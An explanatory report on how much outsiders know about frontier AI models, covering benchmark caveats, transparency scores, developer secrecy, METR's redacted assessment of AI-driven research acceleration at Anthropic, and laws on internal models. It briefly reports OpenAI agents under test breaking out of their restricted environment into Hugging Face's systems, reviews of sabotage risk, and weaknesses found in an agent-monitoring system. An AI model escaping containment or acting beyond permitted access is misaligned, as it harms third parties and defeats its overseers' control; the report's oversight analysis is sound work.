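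Small changes in setup also affect a model's results. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long sessions. It also found that several copies of the same model working in parallel got better results in less time than one copy.

The largest known example is the fluid-motion proof. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once, and OpenAI's work on the problem took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. Those tokens would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million. By comparison, the average October result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A test with an ordinary budget can't show what a model might do with thousands of times as much compute.

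Comparisons between companies have similar problems. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost. But it ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a lower one, which may explain some of the cost difference. Fable's score also covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model took over, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Including those nine could move Fable's average by a few points in either direction.

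Safeguards lower test scores in the areas that worry governments most. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" level of cyber risk and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities, so a customer who tests the public version will underestimate the model's hacking ability.

### What developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on how much they tell the public. A company's score on their Foundation Model Transparency Index is how many of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the wages it pays people who label data. The ten developers in the first edition averaged 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The average rose to 58 in the second edition and fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

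The fall partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. The new companies can't explain the whole fall, because Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. But Meta and Mistral also faced the stricter indicators. Separating a real decline from the effect of those indicators would require scoring the 2025 companies on the 2024 indicators.

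The 2025 edition found companies most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models after release. They were more willing to publish test results, but often gave little detail about their methods. So outsiders learn more about what a model can do than about the data and compute used to build it, and they often can't reproduce the published scores.

### Why developers hide and why they boast

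Competition is the most common reason for secrecy. Buck reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already knew that model size and training data should grow together when DeepMind published the result in 2022. OpenAI also kept quiet about training models to reason with reinforcement learning, apparently in the mistaken belief that its rivals already knew about it.

Developers also hold models back because the models could do harm. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview partly because of its hacking skills. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI slowed its work on new models the next month. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*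 (2026). These safety reasons can be sincere, but withholding a model also benefits the developer by keeping it from competitors.

Developers' reasons to exaggerate are mostly financial. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Both companies have turned mathematics into a form of marketing, according to *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* in the Hindustan Times. Spectacular results also help with recruitment, because researchers want to work with the best models. In his blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University asks why OpenAI needed to attempt 4,000 problems if its aim was to improve a product, and suggests that it wanted as much credit as possible.

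Companies sometimes exaggerate what a model can do by mistake. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explains that the model had found existing solutions online. The executive deleted the post. More often a company reports its successes and leaves out the failures. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its model had failed on other major problems, but didn't say how many it had tried. It published that number in October, which let outsiders estimate a success rate for the first time.

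### Does competition keep the gap small?

Buck argues that outsiders miss little because developers compete. A developer that holds back a finished model loses customers to rivals, so OpenAI probably can't delay a release by seven months again. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, which limits the advantage any secret method can give, though Buck notes that open-weight developers probably learned from the outputs of closed models. Employees of AI developers get surprised too, since DeepSeek-V3 and the public's response to ChatGPT were both better than most of them had expected.

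Events in 2026 only partly support this, because competition seems to speed up announcements more reliably than releases. OpenAI began its work on the fluid-motion problem after hearing a rumour about a competitor's result, and published within a week or so. But it kept the model itself inside the company, and customers waited nearly two months to get a replacement for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

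Buck also expects the pressure to weaken if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its own models speed up its research. That company could keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one. Faster progress would also widen the gap in ability, even if the delay stayed the same. If the Capabilities Index rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, a delay of 2.5 months would hide about 6 points instead of 3. California's SB 53 law already requires large developers to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public.

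## What did outsiders find when a developer let them in?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic allowed staff of METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, to study its internal records on how it builds models. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether its own AI tools were the reason. METR published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI now accounted for most of the difference. Readers can't check either conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found useful.

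### What METR saw

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two researchers who METR believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up.

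Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the Anthropic records it could use. They included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in each kind of training, and past efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, how much code teams wrote and how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. Outsiders without this access have to estimate most of it from chip sales, prices and public test scores.

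Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and some topics were left out of the interviews for the same reason. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

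### How much faster the scores rose

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on it, but since October 2025 they have gained about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). The models gained about as much in one year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

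The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the estimate also depends on which models METR included and how hard it assumed the benchmark tasks were. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 times, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of these choices fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" therefore also relied on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with this judgement, and METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

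When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 20 points a year before October 2025, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times.

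The index mainly covers tasks that a program or a grading guide can check, and Anthropic's models score close to full marks on more and more of them. METR was unsure how far its estimate applied to messier work. But METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical abilities, and that some growth rates had recently risen again.

### What the unreleased models added

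Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models with METR. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The scores of released models alone fit two accounts. Either Anthropic's rate of progress rose and stayed high, or Claude Mythos Preview produced a single jump in April 2026 and progress then returned to its old pace. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's index. A model comparably strong for its time, six months later, would have scored about 169 if progress had returned to 15.5 points a year, and about 176 at 29 points a year. Only models that came after Mythos Preview can show which account is right, and the unreleased models added several to a short record.

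The results from the unreleased models favoured a lasting change over a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 times in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and that adding the recent internal models raised it to 1.9. That increase is small beside an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the unreleased models matter mainly because they make a single jump less plausible. They don't rule out a jump combined with a lasting change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well.

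The unreleased models were not far ahead of the public ones on the index. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates on the graph with two released models, and dprkay puts the gaps at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same pre-trained model. An outsider who had tested every public model could therefore have estimated Anthropic's general level fairly well, but how quickly it was changing much less well.

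Model 2's lead looks larger on the skill that matters most for speeding up research. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for the later Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work, or withheld it because it was dangerous or could have helped rivals speed up.

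### How much of the change came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the explanation for its faster model improvement that outsiders had found easiest to propose. In late 2025, several causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic was then improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

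The 80 percent figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff said AI mostly helped people do research and did little of the important work alone, although some described early signs that this was about to change.

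Employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because it came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. People also judge their own productivity badly. Even an accurate figure would measure only how fast employees do their tasks, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the chips to run it.

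A 12-fold gain for each person and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from both training compute and better software. If growth in compute doesn't speed up, all of the extra progress has to come from software.

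Suppose that each year training compute grows fourfold and software becomes ten times as efficient, so effective compute grows 40-fold. To make two years' progress in one, a developer needs 40 × 40, or 1,600 times as much effective compute. Compute still grows only fourfold, so software has to improve 400-fold in a year instead of tenfold, which is 2.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If software normally improves threefold a year, it would have to improve 36-fold, which is 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2 to 3 times.

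Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiment compute matter equally:

pace of software discovery = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates a gain of very roughly ten times, close to the 12 times that employees reported.

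The match does not strongly support the polls, because it depends on the square-root assumption. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, the twofold to threefold pace would need only about 3 to 5 times the labour. If labour mattered half as much, that pace would need 8 to 27 times the labour. The 400-fold software gain is also far above most published estimates. Part of the faster rise in scores may therefore come from reinforcement learning, which is especially good at improving performance on the kind of gradable tasks that the index measures.

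### Two versions of one risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as large but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

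The wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at that number. Under the company's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

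Anthropic has since told investors, in a filing made before it listed its shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is two, and a measurement with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show that a company is just below it, so the company has a lot of room to decide when the rule applies.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

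METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's conclusions did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it learned more, and readers can't see what changed it.

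Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the cuts in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. Publishing them, he added, could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

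This argument is stronger for methods than for totals. A rival who learned that Anthropic's software had become, for example, 30 times as efficient in a year would not know how to do the same. But developers have often moved quickly once they knew that something worked, as they did after ChatGPT and o1, and they could use a breakdown of the gains to decide where to look. The public loses a great deal, though, because outside estimates of software progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and the figures that Anthropic removed could have narrowed that range.

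METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The public can't weigh that evidence or compare it with other sources, so it has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

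Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trusted reviewers are a poor substitute for published evidence. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how accounts should look, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Outside researchers therefore need to see the evidence to develop the methods. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena the full report, an idea from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

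Anthropic also had less reason than usual to hide the main conclusion. It was about to sell shares, and investors may well like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. The episode doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a finding that hurt it commercially.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR's earlier work with Anthropic mostly involved checking arguments the company had written. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

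The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk from automated research was low, and METR found that its evidence did not adequately support this. Among other problems, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it, which is roughly what METR reported six months later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted how much of the case depended on tests and surveys that the public could not see.

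METR also studied several companies at once for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR was looking for signs that AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. It wrote one public report and a private report for each company. The table compares the terms.

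| Review | What METR could see | Control over what it published |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic's report with and without redactions, plus other material | METR examined the redactions and judged them justified on balance |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other material | METR described what the public version left out |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Some of the non-public evidence, partly from other joint work | METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published more |
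| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models, their chains of thought and non-public evidence | Companies approved the non-public evidence but had no editorial control |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Records of training, compute, staff and unreleased models, but not the models themselves | Anthropic could remove anything non-public |

Anthropic gave METR the most detailed information for the November assessment, and it also removed the most. This makes sense for a company, since records of how it trains models are worth more to a rival than a test of how a model behaves. Outsiders will therefore probably find it easier to publish evidence about what internal models do than about the compute, data and algorithms behind them.

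Access can also reveal faults that testing a released model would not. Bot Mutiny reports that in 2026 METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not confirmed this.

### What the law requires about internal models

All of this access was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its main duties on those that also earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework that includes how they manage the risks of using their models internally. The quarterly risk summaries they send to the state's emergency office are exempt from public-records requests. A developer must publish a report on a specific model only when it makes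 that model available to others, so Anthropic could use Model 2 indefinitely without publishing anything about it under that rule.

The European Union's AI Act applies to models that developers place on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of its successor's code might count as essential to a later product, but the wording leaves this open. Regulators can request technical documents on covered models, including details of the compute used in training, but developers don't have to publish them.

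The public currently learns more from Anthropic's own policy than from either law. The company's August risk report described Model 2, which had not been released, and covered events up to 15 July. A month was a short delay when the company adopted the practice, but at 29 points a year it now leaves out about 2.4 points of progress, more than the gap between Model 2 and the public model of the same date.

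### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies permanently. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to do so. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This arrangement is separate from the 11-week assessment, which Anthropic and METR had planned earlier in the year.

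The resident team has better publication terms. Anthropic can't veto its findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, needs permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

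The terms were hard to negotiate. Reuters reported days before the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR's own conditions included private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined both companies in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluation. The companies still choose their own evaluators.

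Anthropic compared the scheme to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and Krell wants their number to grow as the models become more capable. Unlike METR, bank examiners also work for the state, and a bank can't end their access if it dislikes what they find.
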